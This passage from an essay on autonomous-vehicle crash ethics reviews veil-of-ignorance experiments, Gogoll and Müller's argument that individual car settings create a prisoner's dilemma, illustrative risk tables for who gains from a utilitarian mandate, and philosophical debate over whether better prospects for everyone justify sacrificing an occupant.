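When real buyers walk, the cars that might hit them belong mostly to other people. Buying a utilitarian car therefore protects pedestrians other than the buyer, whose own safety on foot depends on what everyone else has bought. This separation makes free-riding possible. The two-position scenario removes it, so the experiment may have closed the gap by eliminating the social dilemma.

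Martin, Kusev and van Schaik reply in advance that all buyers are pedestrians too, for example when they cross a road or step out of their own AV. That gives a buyer good reason to care how AVs in general behave, but a much weaker reason to choose a utilitarian car over a self-protective one, because the choice hardly affects the cars the buyer will meet while walking.

The two-position description suits a vote on a rule for all vehicles much better, because a voter will meet the regulated cars both as a passenger and as a pedestrian. The two experiments agree in direction despite the dispute about odds, perhaps because each encourages people to think of a crash policy as applying to them in both roles.

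Martin, Kusev and van Schaik nevertheless reject the claim that a utilitarian policy would have to delay the adoption of AVs, and recommend that manufacturers present both positions when they advertise safety features. Such an advertisement might win support for utilitarian cars in general, but a customer who agreed with it could still buy a self-protective model if a rival sold one.

### A third option behind the veil

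Both designs gave people only two options, so neither could show whether people behind a veil want to minimise deaths or follow some other impartial rule. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, added a third option, the maximin rule, which favours the worst-off person, as the Rawlsian car in Sui's survey does. Harsanyi thought that people with an equal chance of being anyone would instead maximise the average result.

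In the first of two studies, 239 Italians considered an AV that carried one passenger and had three pedestrians in its path, the third just behind the other two. The car could make one of three manoeuvres, each described to participants only by percentage chances of survival.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Third pedestrian | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
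| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Minimise deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

Every participant chose three times, with the same numbers but more information each time. They first saw the four chances without knowing which belonged to whom. They then learned which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, but not which of these people they were. Finally, half learned that they were the passenger and half that they were one of the two pedestrians in most danger.

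| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Minimise deaths | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances only | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| The chances and everyone's role, but not their own | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| That they were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| That they were a pedestrian | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Bruno and colleagues expected maximin to do best when participants knew least, as in Rawls's version, and minimising deaths to do best once they knew the roles, but found the reverse. They suggest that labelling the people made participants more willing to spread the risk among them.

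Bruno and colleagues describe the expected utility of the maximin manoeuvre as just below that of minimising deaths, but its survival chances add up to 2.08 people, compared with 2.98 for minimising deaths. It saves hardly more lives than protecting the passenger does. Even so, between a third and two-fifths of the participants behind the two veils chose it, apparently because it gave everyone at least a 38% chance of survival. This is evidence against the assumption that people who don't know their own position will all choose to minimise deaths.

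The choices behind the second veil also bear on the dispute about odds. According to the paper, participants knew that they had even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. If they took this to mean a 50% chance of being the passenger, with the other 50% split equally among the pedestrians, protecting the passenger was their safest choice. It gave them a 66% chance of survival, against 50% for minimising deaths and 49% for maximin. If they instead assumed an equal chance of being each of the four people, minimising deaths was safest, at about 75%. Only 6% chose to protect the passenger, so most participants either assumed an equal chance of being each person or were not trying to maximise their own chances of survival.

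When people learned their own role, their choices shifted towards their own interests. Support for minimising deaths fell to 28% among those who became passengers and rose to 72% among those who became pedestrians. But most passengers did not choose the manoeuvre that almost guaranteed their survival. The largest group chose maximin, a compromise that a survey with only two options leaves out. It gave them a 42% chance of living instead of 1% and left the pedestrians some chance too.

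Finally, participants rated cars programmed with each of the three rules. They found the utilitarian car the most morally acceptable and, unlike the American participants in 2016, were also the most willing to buy it. This fits the idea that thinking about both positions makes utilitarian cars more attractive, but the evidence is weak because everyone in the study had been through the two veils, leaving no comparison group. Bruno and colleagues concluded from their two studies that the veil's effect seems to depend on the order in which people receive the information.

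### Assigning people a role

Researchers can test the influence of standpoint more directly by giving people different roles in the same crash and comparing their answers. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, did this in six online experiments and one laboratory experiment, using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and picked the outcome they thought an AV should be programmed to produce. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied how long participants had to answer, with some given five seconds and others thirty in the first experiment.

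In the first experiment, participants chose between the lives of one passenger and one pedestrian on a crossing. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 32% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 31% of observers. People thus somewhat favoured their own position, but about two-thirds of those who imagined being the passenger still chose the outcome in which they died.

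That is far more than the 23% in the 2016 surveys or the similar share in the Czech one. A dislike of swerving probably doesn't explain the difference. In their second experiment, Frank and colleagues reversed the default, so that the car was heading for a barrier and had to change course to hit the pedestrian. The answers did not change significantly.

The pedestrian's right to be in the road is a more likely reason. In Frank's pictures the pedestrian was on a marked crossing, whereas in the American scenario the pedestrians suddenly appear in the car's path. In the laboratory experiment, the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrian was crossing against a red light. An earlier online experiment had found the opposite effect, but the researchers suspected that participants had mistaken the pedestrian's red light for the car's, so they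 redrew the picture.

In the laboratory experiment, 128 people in Denmark each judged 28 crashes, first as observers and then in the other two roles, for a total of 84 decisions each. The crashes varied in how many people were on each side, whether children were present and whether the pedestrians were obeying the lights.

| Imagined role | Sacrificed the pedestrians, up to 60 seconds to decide | Sacrificed the pedestrians, under 5 seconds to decide |
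|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 58% | 55% |
| Observer | 50% | 39% |
| Pedestrian | 43% | 32% |

Role had a larger effect here than online. Taking the passenger's place rather than the pedestrian's multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 2.9, compared with 1.6 in the first online experiment. Participants who move from one role to another can see what the experimenters are varying, which may have exaggerated this effect. The number of passengers had an even larger effect, as having four in the car instead of one multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 4.6.

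Across the six online experiments, the choices of the observers, who were meant to be neutral, were statistically indistinguishable from those of participants who imagined being passengers. Frank and colleagues suggest that the passenger's viewpoint comes more easily to people who often travel by car, as most of their participants did. That gives some support to Martin's group, since people may lean towards the passenger's side even without being asked to. In the Danish laboratory, however, the observers' choices fell between those of the other two roles.

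Another online experiment varied only where the passenger sat. The car was driving itself and the picture showed no steering wheel, so the passenger had no more control in the front than in the back. Among people imagining themselves as the passenger, 18% sacrificed the pedestrian when they sat in front and 45% when they sat in the back. Frank and colleagues infer that participants held the person in the usual driver's seat partly responsible for the car. If so, people may be less willing to sacrifice someone in the back of a driverless taxi than experiments picturing a front-seat passenger suggest.

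Other studies also find that roles matter. According to Bruno and colleagues, Mayer and colleagues (2021) varied the number of people in written scenarios. Participants favoured saving the greater number overall, but tended to protect themselves when one person's death would save no more than about five. The standard scenario behind the 2016 result has ten pedestrians, well above that threshold, so someone who accepts the sacrifice there might reject it in a crash with two or three.

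Bruno and colleagues also cite an earlier study of their own that seems to point the other way. In it, people were more likely to endorse the utilitarian choice in AV dilemmas when it meant sacrificing themselves. People might think that giving up their own life for others is easier to justify than giving up someone else's. But in the first two experiments by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, moral judgements were about the same whether the passenger was the participant or a stranger. Only spending was lower when participants imagined themselves in the seat. The effect of the participant's role on purchases is therefore better established than its effect on moral approval of self-sacrifice.

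Frank's main comparisons, none of which concerned buying a car, show that people's views on how an AV should be programmed depend partly on whose position they imagine being in. The moral answers in a survey are therefore not a neutral standard against which to measure selfish purchases. But the effect is limited. In the first experiment, changing places with the pedestrian altered the answers of about one person in ten.

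### Acting the choice out

A questionnaire gives people time that a driver in an emergency does not have, and Frank and colleagues found that this time affects their choices. In the first experiment, participants sacrificed the pedestrian in 36.5% of cases when they had up to thirty seconds to decide and in 21.5% when they had to hurry. Rushed participants were also more likely to let two passengers die to spare one pedestrian. Frank and colleagues connect this to Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that people who judge quickly and emotionally tend to follow simple rules, such as not harming an innocent person, while people who reason more slowly give more weight to the number of lives at stake.

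The evidence on speed is mixed. Kusev and colleagues, whose work Martin and colleagues review, found that people who had full information about a trolley case and chose to save five decided fastest. Counting lives may be slow mainly when people have to work out what each option involves. Frank's participants had to interpret two pictures in five seconds, so some of their answers may reflect incomplete understanding rather than a different moral view.

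Virtual reality lets researchers show people a crash instead of describing it. Faulhaber and colleagues at Osnabrück had participants drive a virtual car through moral dilemmas. In one condition, the driver could be the one sacrificed. They gave their main result in the title of their 2018 paper, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by utilitarianism*.

Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) also used virtual reality to change the viewpoint. According to Bruno and colleagues, participants saw dilemmas involving self-driving and ordinary cars from the position of a car occupant, a pedestrian or an onlooker. Their moral judgements shifted towards protecting whoever's position they occupied. The role effect therefore does not depend on people imagining themselves in a written story.

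Simulation adds a visible street, approaching figures and, in a driving study, the physical act of steering. These features help predict what human drivers would do. It is less clear that they improve the evidence about crash policies, because programmers and buyers do not make their choices during an emergency. If quick and considered answers differ, using a driving simulator to guide programming requires an argument for preferring the quick ones.

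A participant who steers into a virtual wall in a simulator is unharmed, just as the participants who divided £50,000 had no money to lose. Frank and colleagues expected the largest differences to lie between what people do on a real road and what they say in a survey at home. Virtual reality makes the experience more like being on a real road, but participants risk no more than they would in a survey.

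## The argument that minimising deaths lowers everyone's risk

Many participants in the veil experiments chose to minimise deaths when they did not know who they would be. Real road users know roughly how often they ride and walk, and whether a policy of minimising deaths would make them safer depends on those habits. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that such a policy would be in everyone's interest, but that people would not arrive at it if each chose their own car's settings.

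### Why free choice would favour self-protective cars

Gogoll and Müller were arguing against the idea that each owner should decide how their car reacts to an unavoidable crash. In *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), Jason Millar had complained that hardly anyone was asking who should make that choice. He illustrated the question with the "tunnel problem", which resembles the scenario in the Czech survey. In the version on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, a child is blocking the tunnel, and the car can spare the child only by killing the driver. Millar drew an analogy with medical ethics and concluded that buyers should choose their own settings.

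Pan (2022) outlines Gogoll and Müller's paper in a set of slides, *Autonomous cars*, and reports that they also discuss a tunnel case. The car needs a default reaction to such a case, so someone has to choose one. People disagree about what it should be, and a common way to handle moral disagreement is to let individuals decide for themselves.

The medical analogy fails, however, because a patient who refuses an operation mainly affects her own chances, whereas an owner's crash policy affects everyone near the car. Gogoll and Müller therefore wanted a model in which each person's safety depends on other people's choices. They also wanted it to reflect that people meet in traffic day after day, and that the same person is sometimes in the car whose policy they chose and sometimes in the path of someone else's car.

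They concluded that personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a social dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if they had stayed silent.

In Gogoll and Müller's version, a woman called Johanna plays against everyone else on the road. Traffic is safest for all if every owner chooses to minimise harm. But even if Johanna believes everyone else has done so, she has a strong reason to set her own car to put her life first. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the next step, in which owners who were willing to sacrifice themselves realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them and switch too. The result is "a world in which nobody is ready to sacrifice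 themselves for the greater number". Gogoll and Müller propose that the government impose an industry standard requiring every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

Pan's slides include a calculation from the paper. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. In a dilemma, an average of 1.5 people die if the cars are selfish and 1 if they minimise harm. These figures follow if two people share one car, the third rides alone, and everyone in one of the cars must die. With selfish cars, the deaths are equally likely to be in either car, so the average is halfway between one death and two. With harm-minimising cars, the person riding alone always dies. Someone who doesn't know which seat they will get therefore has a one in three chance of dying, compared with one in two with selfish cars.

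### Four risks in a town of a million people

A larger example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Suppose that a million people face a total of 10 crash dilemmas a year. In each one, the car can save either its lone occupant or five pedestrians, but not both. Everyone rides in their own AV and is equally likely to end up in each position. Each year, a person then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the occupant and a 5 in 100,000 chance of being one of the pedestrians.

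If all cars are self-protective, 50 pedestrians die a year, or 5 deaths per 100,000 people. If all cars are utilitarian, 10 occupants die a year, or 1 death per 100,000 people. The table also includes the cases in which one buyer chooses differently from everyone else.

| One buyer's annual risk of death per 100,000 | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
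| The buyer's car is utilitarian | 1 | 6 |
| The buyer's car is self-protective | 0 | 5 |

A buyer with the only self-protective car faces no risk from these dilemmas, because her own car never sacrifices her and other people's cars swerve away from her when she is on foot. A buyer with the only utilitarian car faces a risk of 1 as an occupant and a risk of 5 as a pedestrian.

In either column, the self-protective car lowers the buyer's risk by 1. Game theorists call such a choice dominant because it is better for the person making it whatever everyone else does. But if everyone makes it, everyone's risk is 5, when it could have been 1.

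The harm is easy to overlook because it is spread across many people. A buyer who switches from a utilitarian to a self-protective car removes a 1 in 100,000 risk to herself. Her car may now kill five pedestrians instead of her, but they could be any five of a million people, so each person's risk rises by only 5 in 100 billion. Nobody would notice that increase, but a million such switches would add 5 in 100,000 to everyone's risk.

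Repetition alone does not solve the problem. In some repeated dilemmas, people cooperate because they can refuse to deal with anyone who cheated them, as when a shopkeeper drops a dishonest supplier. But pedestrians mostly meet the cars of strangers and can't see how the owners have set them, so they can't reward a considerate owner or punish a selfish one.

The table covers only the buyer's own risk of dying, but many people also care about the risk to others. A utilitarian car raises its buyer's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the risk to other people by five times as much. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who values a stranger's life at more than a fifth of their own. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves, which suggests that most owners, but not all, would choose self-protection. In a representative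 survey in Germany, Krügel found that participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

A mixture of settings is therefore more likely than the complete collapse that Gogoll and Müller describe. If half of the cars in the illustration were self-protective, their owners would each have a risk of 2.5 per 100,000, while the owners of utilitarian cars, who had chosen to protect others, would each have a risk of 3.5. Both groups would be less safe than if all the cars were utilitarian.

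### When a person gains from the policy

The illustration gives everyone the same exposure. To drop that assumption, let p be a person's yearly chance of being the occupant in a dilemma where the two policies differ, and let q be their yearly chance of being one of the pedestrians. The person's risk is q if all cars are self-protective and p if all are utilitarian. It is 0 if theirs is the only self-protective car and p + q if theirs is the only utilitarian one.

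A self-protective car always saves its owner p, so choosing one is the dominant strategy for anyone who ever rides. The same person could still gain from *everyone* having a utilitarian car, but only if q is greater than p. The next table applies this condition to people with different habits in the same town.

| Person | Occupant risk, as a multiple of the average | Pedestrian risk, as a multiple of the average | Risk per 100,000 if all cars are self-protective (q) | Risk per 100,000 if all cars are utilitarian (p) |
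|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Walks an average amount, never rides | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Rides a lot, walks an average amount | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Rides a lot, walks little | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Rides an average amount, hardly walks | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The person with three times the average occupant risk still gains from the utilitarian policy if she also walks an average amount, because each dilemma involves five pedestrians and only one occupant. If her pedestrian risk is only 0.4 times the average, the policy raises her risk from 2 to 3. In this town, people lose when their occupant multiple is more than five times their pedestrian multiple. With two pedestrians in each dilemma, they would lose when it was more than twice as large, so more people would lose.

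People whose risk would rise if all cars were utilitarian are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would like to have the only self-protective car, but they would also prefer all cars to be self-protective rather than all utilitarian. Voting against a utilitarian mandate is therefore consistent with their long-term interest. Some of the Americans who opposed regulation in the 2016 surveys may have been in this position.

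The people most likely to lose out are those who travel door to door by car and seldom cross a road on foot. They include people with long commutes, people in suburbs without pavements, and some disabled people who can't walk far and did not choose to depend on a car.

How often someone rides alone also affects whether they gain, because a utilitarian car sacrifices its occupants only when they are outnumbered. If the same person in Gogoll and Müller's small model always rides alone and the other two always share a car, each of the three has a one in two chance of dying under selfish settings. Under the mandate, the pair's risk falls to zero and the lone traveller is certain to die. The average risk still falls from one half to one third, as before. The conclusion that everybody gains therefore assumes that everybody is equally likely to be in either car.

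Gogoll and Müller considered whether a mandate would encourage people to share cars for this reason. They also suggested that some people might pay others to ride with them, but thought this very unlikely to matter.

People do change positions over the years, which supports the argument up to a point. Suppose someone spends 30 years riding a lot and walking little, and another 50 years with average habits. Under the utilitarian policy, her risk of death is higher by 1 per 100,000 in each of the 30 years and lower by 4 per 100,000 in each of the 50, so she is better off over her whole life. But a government would introduce the policy when people were at different stages of their lives. Someone who expects to go on riding a lot and walking little would lose, and repetition would only expose that person to unfavourable odds more often.

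In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Berkey expects such exceptions to be unusual. He argues that minimising total harm will tend to equalise people's prospects, because nobody can generally predict who will be where in a future conflict. His example of an exception is a person who regularly travels a road in only one direction, when minimising harm on that road tends to mean harming people going that way.

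This is plausible for conflicts between two vehicles, Berkey's main subject, because a driver is about as likely to be in one car as in the other. Whether someone is more often an occupant or a pedestrian is more predictable, because it depends on where they live, how they get to work and whether they can walk. Losers may therefore be more common in the standard crash dilemma than in Berkey's cases. How common they are depends on the real distribution of p and q, which no one can work out from a thought experiment.

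### Fewer deaths, lower average risk and lower risk for each person

When defenders of utilitarian vehicles say that people would be safer, they may mean that fewer people would die, that the average risk would fall, or that each person's own risk would fall. In a population of fixed size, fewer expected deaths and a lower average risk are equivalent, because the average risk is the number of expected deaths divided by the number of people. The claim about each person's risk is stronger, and the policy is an ex ante Pareto improvement only if that claim is true.

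Suppose 200,000 of the million people ride a lot and walk little, like the person whose risk goes from 2 to 3. For the averages to stay the same, the other 800,000 must ride less and walk more than average.

| Group | Expected deaths a year if all cars are self-protective | Expected deaths a year if all cars are utilitarian | Change in each person's risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 who ride a lot and walk little | 4 | 6 | from 2 to 3 |
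| 800,000 others | 46 | 4 | from 5.75 to 0.5 |
| Whole town | 50 | 10 | average from 5 to 1 |

The utilitarian policy saves 40 lives a year and cuts the average risk by four-fifths. It also makes one person in five less safe, so it is not an ex ante Pareto improvement.

Gogoll and Müller say a mandate is in people's own interest, and Bracanović reports their view that personal settings raise *everyone's* probability of dying in traffic. Their model supports this because it assumes everyone is equally exposed to risk.

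Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, review their veil-of-ignorance experiments and argue that the findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. They recommend the veil as a way to make impartial decisions that promote the greater good, in areas from self-driving cars to health care and charitable giving. Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of being anyone in the town would choose the utilitarian policy, because it cuts their risk from 5 to 1. But this is the average risk, and the 200,000 heavy riders know that their own risk is different. The veil gives them a reason to be impartial, which they may accept, but it does not show that they benefit.

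A member of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving relied on a different kind of ignorance in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. The interviewer asked how a car could reduce casualties when Germany's constitutional court had ruled out shooting down a hijacked airliner to save a larger group of people on the ground. The member replied that the people on the airliner are real and identifiable, whereas a general program reduces casualties without anyone knowing who the victims will be.

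Not knowing who will die does not make everyone equally likely to be a victim. A motor insurer can't name the customers who will crash next year but still charges teenagers more. Similarly, a programmer may have no idea who will die but still know that the policy shifts danger towards people who ride alone.

Geoff Keeling, whose work Berkey cites, uses Pareto efficiency to judge the outcomes of a single crash. In his example, a driverless car comes round a blind bend and meets a speeding car driven by a human. If the driverless car brakes, its passenger and the other driver will probably both die. If it swerves off the road, its passenger will probably still die but the other driver will live. Swerving makes the other driver better off and the passenger no worse off, so Keeling thinks programming the car to swerve is justified. He argues that utilitarians, contractualists and deontologists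 all have reason to agree.

Keeling's principle applies only when one outcome is at least as good for every person as any alternative. It doesn't apply to the case of the ten pedestrians, where each course is worse for somebody, so it can't support a general policy of minimising deaths. Defenders of that policy who want to appeal to mutual benefit have to rely on people's prospects, and then address the people whose prospects get worse.

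### Compensation and the safety of driverless cars in general

One response is to compensate the people who lose from the policy. Suppose that everyone in the town would accept an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death for £20 a year. Paying £20 to each of the 200,000 heavy riders would cost £4 million, or £5 for each of the other 800,000 people. At the same rate, the reduction in risk is worth £105 to each of those 800,000, so they would still be much better off after paying. The heavy riders would be no worse off, so the policy and payment together would be an ex ante Pareto improvement.

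Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement when the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. The utilitarian policy passes this weaker test in the example even if nobody pays anything. But a heavy rider who receives no money is still worse off, and the mere possibility of payment gives them no self-interested reason to accept the policy.

Paying the losers would also be awkward. The government would need to know how much each person walks, rides and rides alone, and people would have a reason to misreport it. People who walk more would pay people who ride more, in return for cars no longer killing pedestrians to save their riders, and many pedestrians would object to that.

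Berkey would probably object as well. He thinks that people who ride in vehicles should bear more of the danger than pedestrians and cyclists, who impose little or no risk on others. On this view, the heavy riders have no claim to compensation. But anyone who gives this answer is appealing to fairness and no longer arguing that the policy benefits everyone.

The other response is that automation will make everyone so much safer that a small loss in crash dilemmas hardly matters. Suppose a frequent rider's total risk on today's roads is 12 per 100,000, and AVs would reduce her risk from everything except crash dilemmas to 4. Adding the dilemmas brings her total to 6 with self-protective AVs and 7 with utilitarian ones. Her risk with utilitarian AVs would then be 5 per 100,000 lower than it is today, but 1 per 100,000 higher than with self-protective AVs.

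Automation combined with a utilitarian policy can therefore be an ex ante Pareto improvement on today's traffic, even though the policy by itself is not. Today's traffic is the right comparison if people must accept or reject the whole package. But if AVs will be available under either crash policy, the safety gains from automation are no reason to choose one policy over the other. If a utilitarian mandate put people off buying AVs, it would delay those gains.

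Defenders of self-protective vehicles can also argue that their vehicles would reduce the danger to all road users, so nobody could complain about them. In reply, Berkey agrees that self-protective AVs would be better than no AVs, but he doubts that this is the real choice, because people who understood how much safer AVs were should be willing to ride in ones that don't always put them first. He also denies that a gain for everyone is enough to justify a policy when an alternative does at least as much good overall and shares it more fairly. If he is right, a heavy rider's gain compared with today isn't enough to justify utilitarian vehicles either.

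### Roads shared with human drivers

Gogoll and Müller's model assumes that everyone rides in an autonomous vehicle (AV). Berkey considers the years when AVs share the road with human-driven cars. He expects AVs to be luxury goods at first, so if they prioritise their occupants, they will shift danger from wealthier people to people who can't afford one.

He describes two cases in which a human driver swerves to avoid an animal. In the first, a bus on a narrow cliffside road has swerved into the lane of an oncoming AV with one occupant. If the AV continues, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, with about a 90% chance of losing control and going over the cliff, which would kill the driver and 30 passengers. The expected number of deaths is therefore about 28. If the AV drives into the cliff wall instead, its occupant has about a 10% chance of dying.

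In the second case, a small car with two people in it has stopped across a country road, and an autonomous sport utility vehicle (SUV) can't stop in time. A truck is approaching in the other lane. The final column follows from Berkey's probabilities.

| What the autonomous SUV does | Effect on its occupant | Effect on people in other vehicles | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues and hits the car | most likely a minor injury | the car's passenger almost certainly dies | about 1 |
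| Swerves into a concrete wall | 30% chance of serious injury, 2% chance of death | nobody in the car comes to harm | 0.02 |
| Crosses the other lane to the far shoulder | 90% chance of no injury | 70% chance that the truck hits the car, and then a 90% chance that both people in it die | about 1.26 |

A self-protective SUV would cross the other lane. Its occupant would probably be unhurt, and the SUV might not touch another vehicle, even though its manoeuvre would cause the deadliest of the three results. Berkey points out that AVs could in this way cause crashes in which they are not, strictly speaking, involved. A count of AV crashes would not include this harm.

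Berkey argues that manufacturers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. He counts reducing total harm as such a reason, and would generally accept an unequal distribution that achieved it "even if not everyone would benefit (ex ante)". His case for harm-minimising vehicles therefore does not depend on their lowering everyone's risk.

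Berkey accepts that AV users could claim some priority if everyone had equal access to AVs, since anyone who still drove would then be choosing to endanger others. He rejects the claim as long as access depends on wealth. Large SUVs already protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars, which he also finds troubling. He notes that people in human-driven cars would remain at greater risk even if every AV minimised harm, because many more crashes would involve only human drivers.

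Mixed traffic also changes who gains from a mandate. In the town with equal exposure, suppose that only one person in ten rides in an AV and the rest drive themselves. For simplicity, suppose also that human drivers always stay on course and that both kinds of car meet dilemmas equally often. If the AVs are self-protective, everyone's risk is 5 per 100,000, as before. If the law requires AVs to be utilitarian, an occupant dies instead of five pedestrians in one of the ten dilemmas each year, and total deaths fall from 50 to 46.

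The risk to people who still drive falls to 4.5. The AV riders get the same protection on foot but take on an extra risk of 1 in their cars, so their total rises to 5.5. They become safer than before only when more than a fifth of the town's cars are utilitarian AVs. Below that share, a mandate lowers the average risk but raises the risk to the people who have to buy the cars.

This weakens the prisoner's dilemma argument when governments are most likely to be writing the first rules. Early on, there are too few utilitarian cars for buyers to gain as much safety from other people's cars as they give up in their own. These buyers may still be much safer than they were as drivers, and if Berkey is right about their wealth, they can probably bear the loss more easily than the people they protect. A government could defend the mandate on those grounds, or as a step towards the safer traffic that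 would follow as AVs became more common, but it could not truthfully tell the first buyers that the mandate lowered their own risk that year.

A government could shorten this period by getting human-driven cars off the road. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue that, under certain plausible conditions, driving a standard vehicle instead of riding in an AV would become as impermissible as driving drunk. They argue that a ban on making, selling and buying new standard vehicles would then be justified, for much the same reasons as compulsory vaccination. With such a ban, AV riders would gain from a utilitarian rule sooner, though many people would keep driving the cars they already had.

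In a later chapter, Berkey identifies a second collective action problem, among the manufacturers. He argues that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. But once one firm does so, most customers will buy from it, and another firm's restraint will no longer protect anyone. The other firms are then probably permitted to do the same. The first firm to sell such cars also has the most to gain, and Berkey does not expect many firms to refrain. Ideally, he would have the law require AVs to minimise harm, at least roughly. Gogoll and Müller likewise doubted that carmakers could agree on a standard among themselves, because the industry is global and the standard would go against what customers want.

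## Whether better prospects for everyone justify sacrificing an occupant

Suppose that everyone in the town of a million people rode and walked equally often, so that nobody lost from a utilitarian mandate. Each person's annual risk of dying in a crash dilemma would fall from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but ten times a year a car would drive its own occupant into a wall. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save others, as many people do, may accept these figures and still object to the mandate.

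### Acting for one person at a time

In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare argues that you should do whatever has the best prospects for everybody, even if a moral rule seems to forbid it. His argument starts from the idea that it is fine to act in a person's expected interest when you are dealing with that person alone. He adds that many dealings with individuals may together make up a dealing with a group.

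Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, gives a small version of the kind of case Hare has in mind. Three people are each inside a suitcase. Two of the suitcases lie on a track in front of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that drops the suitcase from the footbridge, which kills the person inside but stops the trolley before it reaches the other two. Pushing the lever lowers each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three.

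We can adapt this case so that you deal with one person at a time by adding a second track with its own trolley and footbridge, and three suitcases full of sand. You have three buttons, one each for A, B and C, that move that person from their place at the first track to the matching place at the second. Once you have moved anyone, the suitcase on the second footbridge falls and stops the second trolley, whatever the suitcase contains.

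Pressing A's button cuts A's chance of dying from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else, so it is hard to see who could object. The same is true of B's and C's buttons. But once you have pressed all three, one person dies and two live, as if you had pushed the lever in the original case. Hare reasons that if each press was fine, pushing the lever must be fine too.

A crash policy can be broken up in the same way. Suppose the cars in a town are self-protective, and a copy of the town has utilitarian cars and a crash-test dummy in place of each resident. Pressing a button swaps Ann, who lives in the real town, with her dummy. Her risk falls from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and nobody else's changes. A million presses, one for each resident, would move everyone to the town with utilitarian cars. Mandating utilitarian cars in the real town would have the same result.

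The footbridge is a harder case for Hare than the crash dilemma. Pushing someone off the footbridge saves the others because that person's body stops the trolley. Swerving saves the pedestrians because the car leaves its lane, and they would live even if the occupant were unhurt. Someone could therefore reject Hare's conclusion about the footbridge and still accept a utilitarian car, perhaps for Foot's reason that a driver should do the least injury he can.

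### The conflict with rules against killing

A deontic constraint is a rule against harming people, even to prevent greater harm to others. Most people who believe in such constraints say you must not drop the suitcase if you know A is in it. They disagree about whether not knowing this changes the answer. The table gives the main positions Kowalczyk distinguishes.

| View | Nobody knows who is where | Everybody knows who is where |
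|---|---|---|
| There is no constraint | push | push |
| The constraint gives way when everyone's prospects improve | push | don't push |
| The constraint holds regardless | don't push | don't push |
| Hare | push | either is permissible |
| Kieran Setiya | either is permissible | don't push |

The view in the second row has some appeal even for people who believe in constraints. Robert Nozick defended constraints by arguing that a person who is sacrificed gets no greater good in return. In the shuffled case, everyone does benefit beforehand, by getting a better chance of living. Kowalczyk cites Frances Kamm and Larry Alexander for the view in the third row that the constraint still holds.

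Hare thinks that once you know who the people are, the details of their lives make your reasons for and against pushing impossible to rank. Setiya replies that the ethics of the case would be the same if the people were duplicates, or strangers you knew nothing about. He instead finds it hard to weigh people's interest in survival against their autonomy in the shuffled case. Kowalczyk answers that the case would look no different if the people were children too young to have any autonomy.

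Kowalczyk also finds a gap in the argument from the buttons. Suppose you know that if you press A's button you will press the other two as well, and that if you don't, you will press none. Pressing A's button then amounts to pushing the lever, so anyone who objects to pushing the lever will also object to pressing the button.

His repair uses a weaker principle, that when a choice affects only one person, you should do what gives that person the best prospects. Pressing one button is then better than pressing none, two is better than one, and three is better than two. But the constraint makes pressing none better than pressing three, so the preferences are circular. Kowalczyk describes a case with a timer in which someone with these preferences ends up letting two people die and needlessly traumatising the third.

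A believer in constraints can escape the circle by refusing to press a button even when it would affect only one person and that person stands to gain. Kowalczyk considers this a kind of fetishism about causes, and concludes that we should give up the constraints. The refusal looks odd compared with ordinary medicine, where surgeons perform dangerous operations when the disease is more dangerous, although they usually ask for the patient's consent first.

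### Deciding as if one knew the outcome

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, deny that better prospects for everyone always justify a choice. In their main example, two boys will soon go blind unless a stranger treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both. The safe medicine leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight. The risky one leaves one boy with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each has an equal chance of the better outcome.

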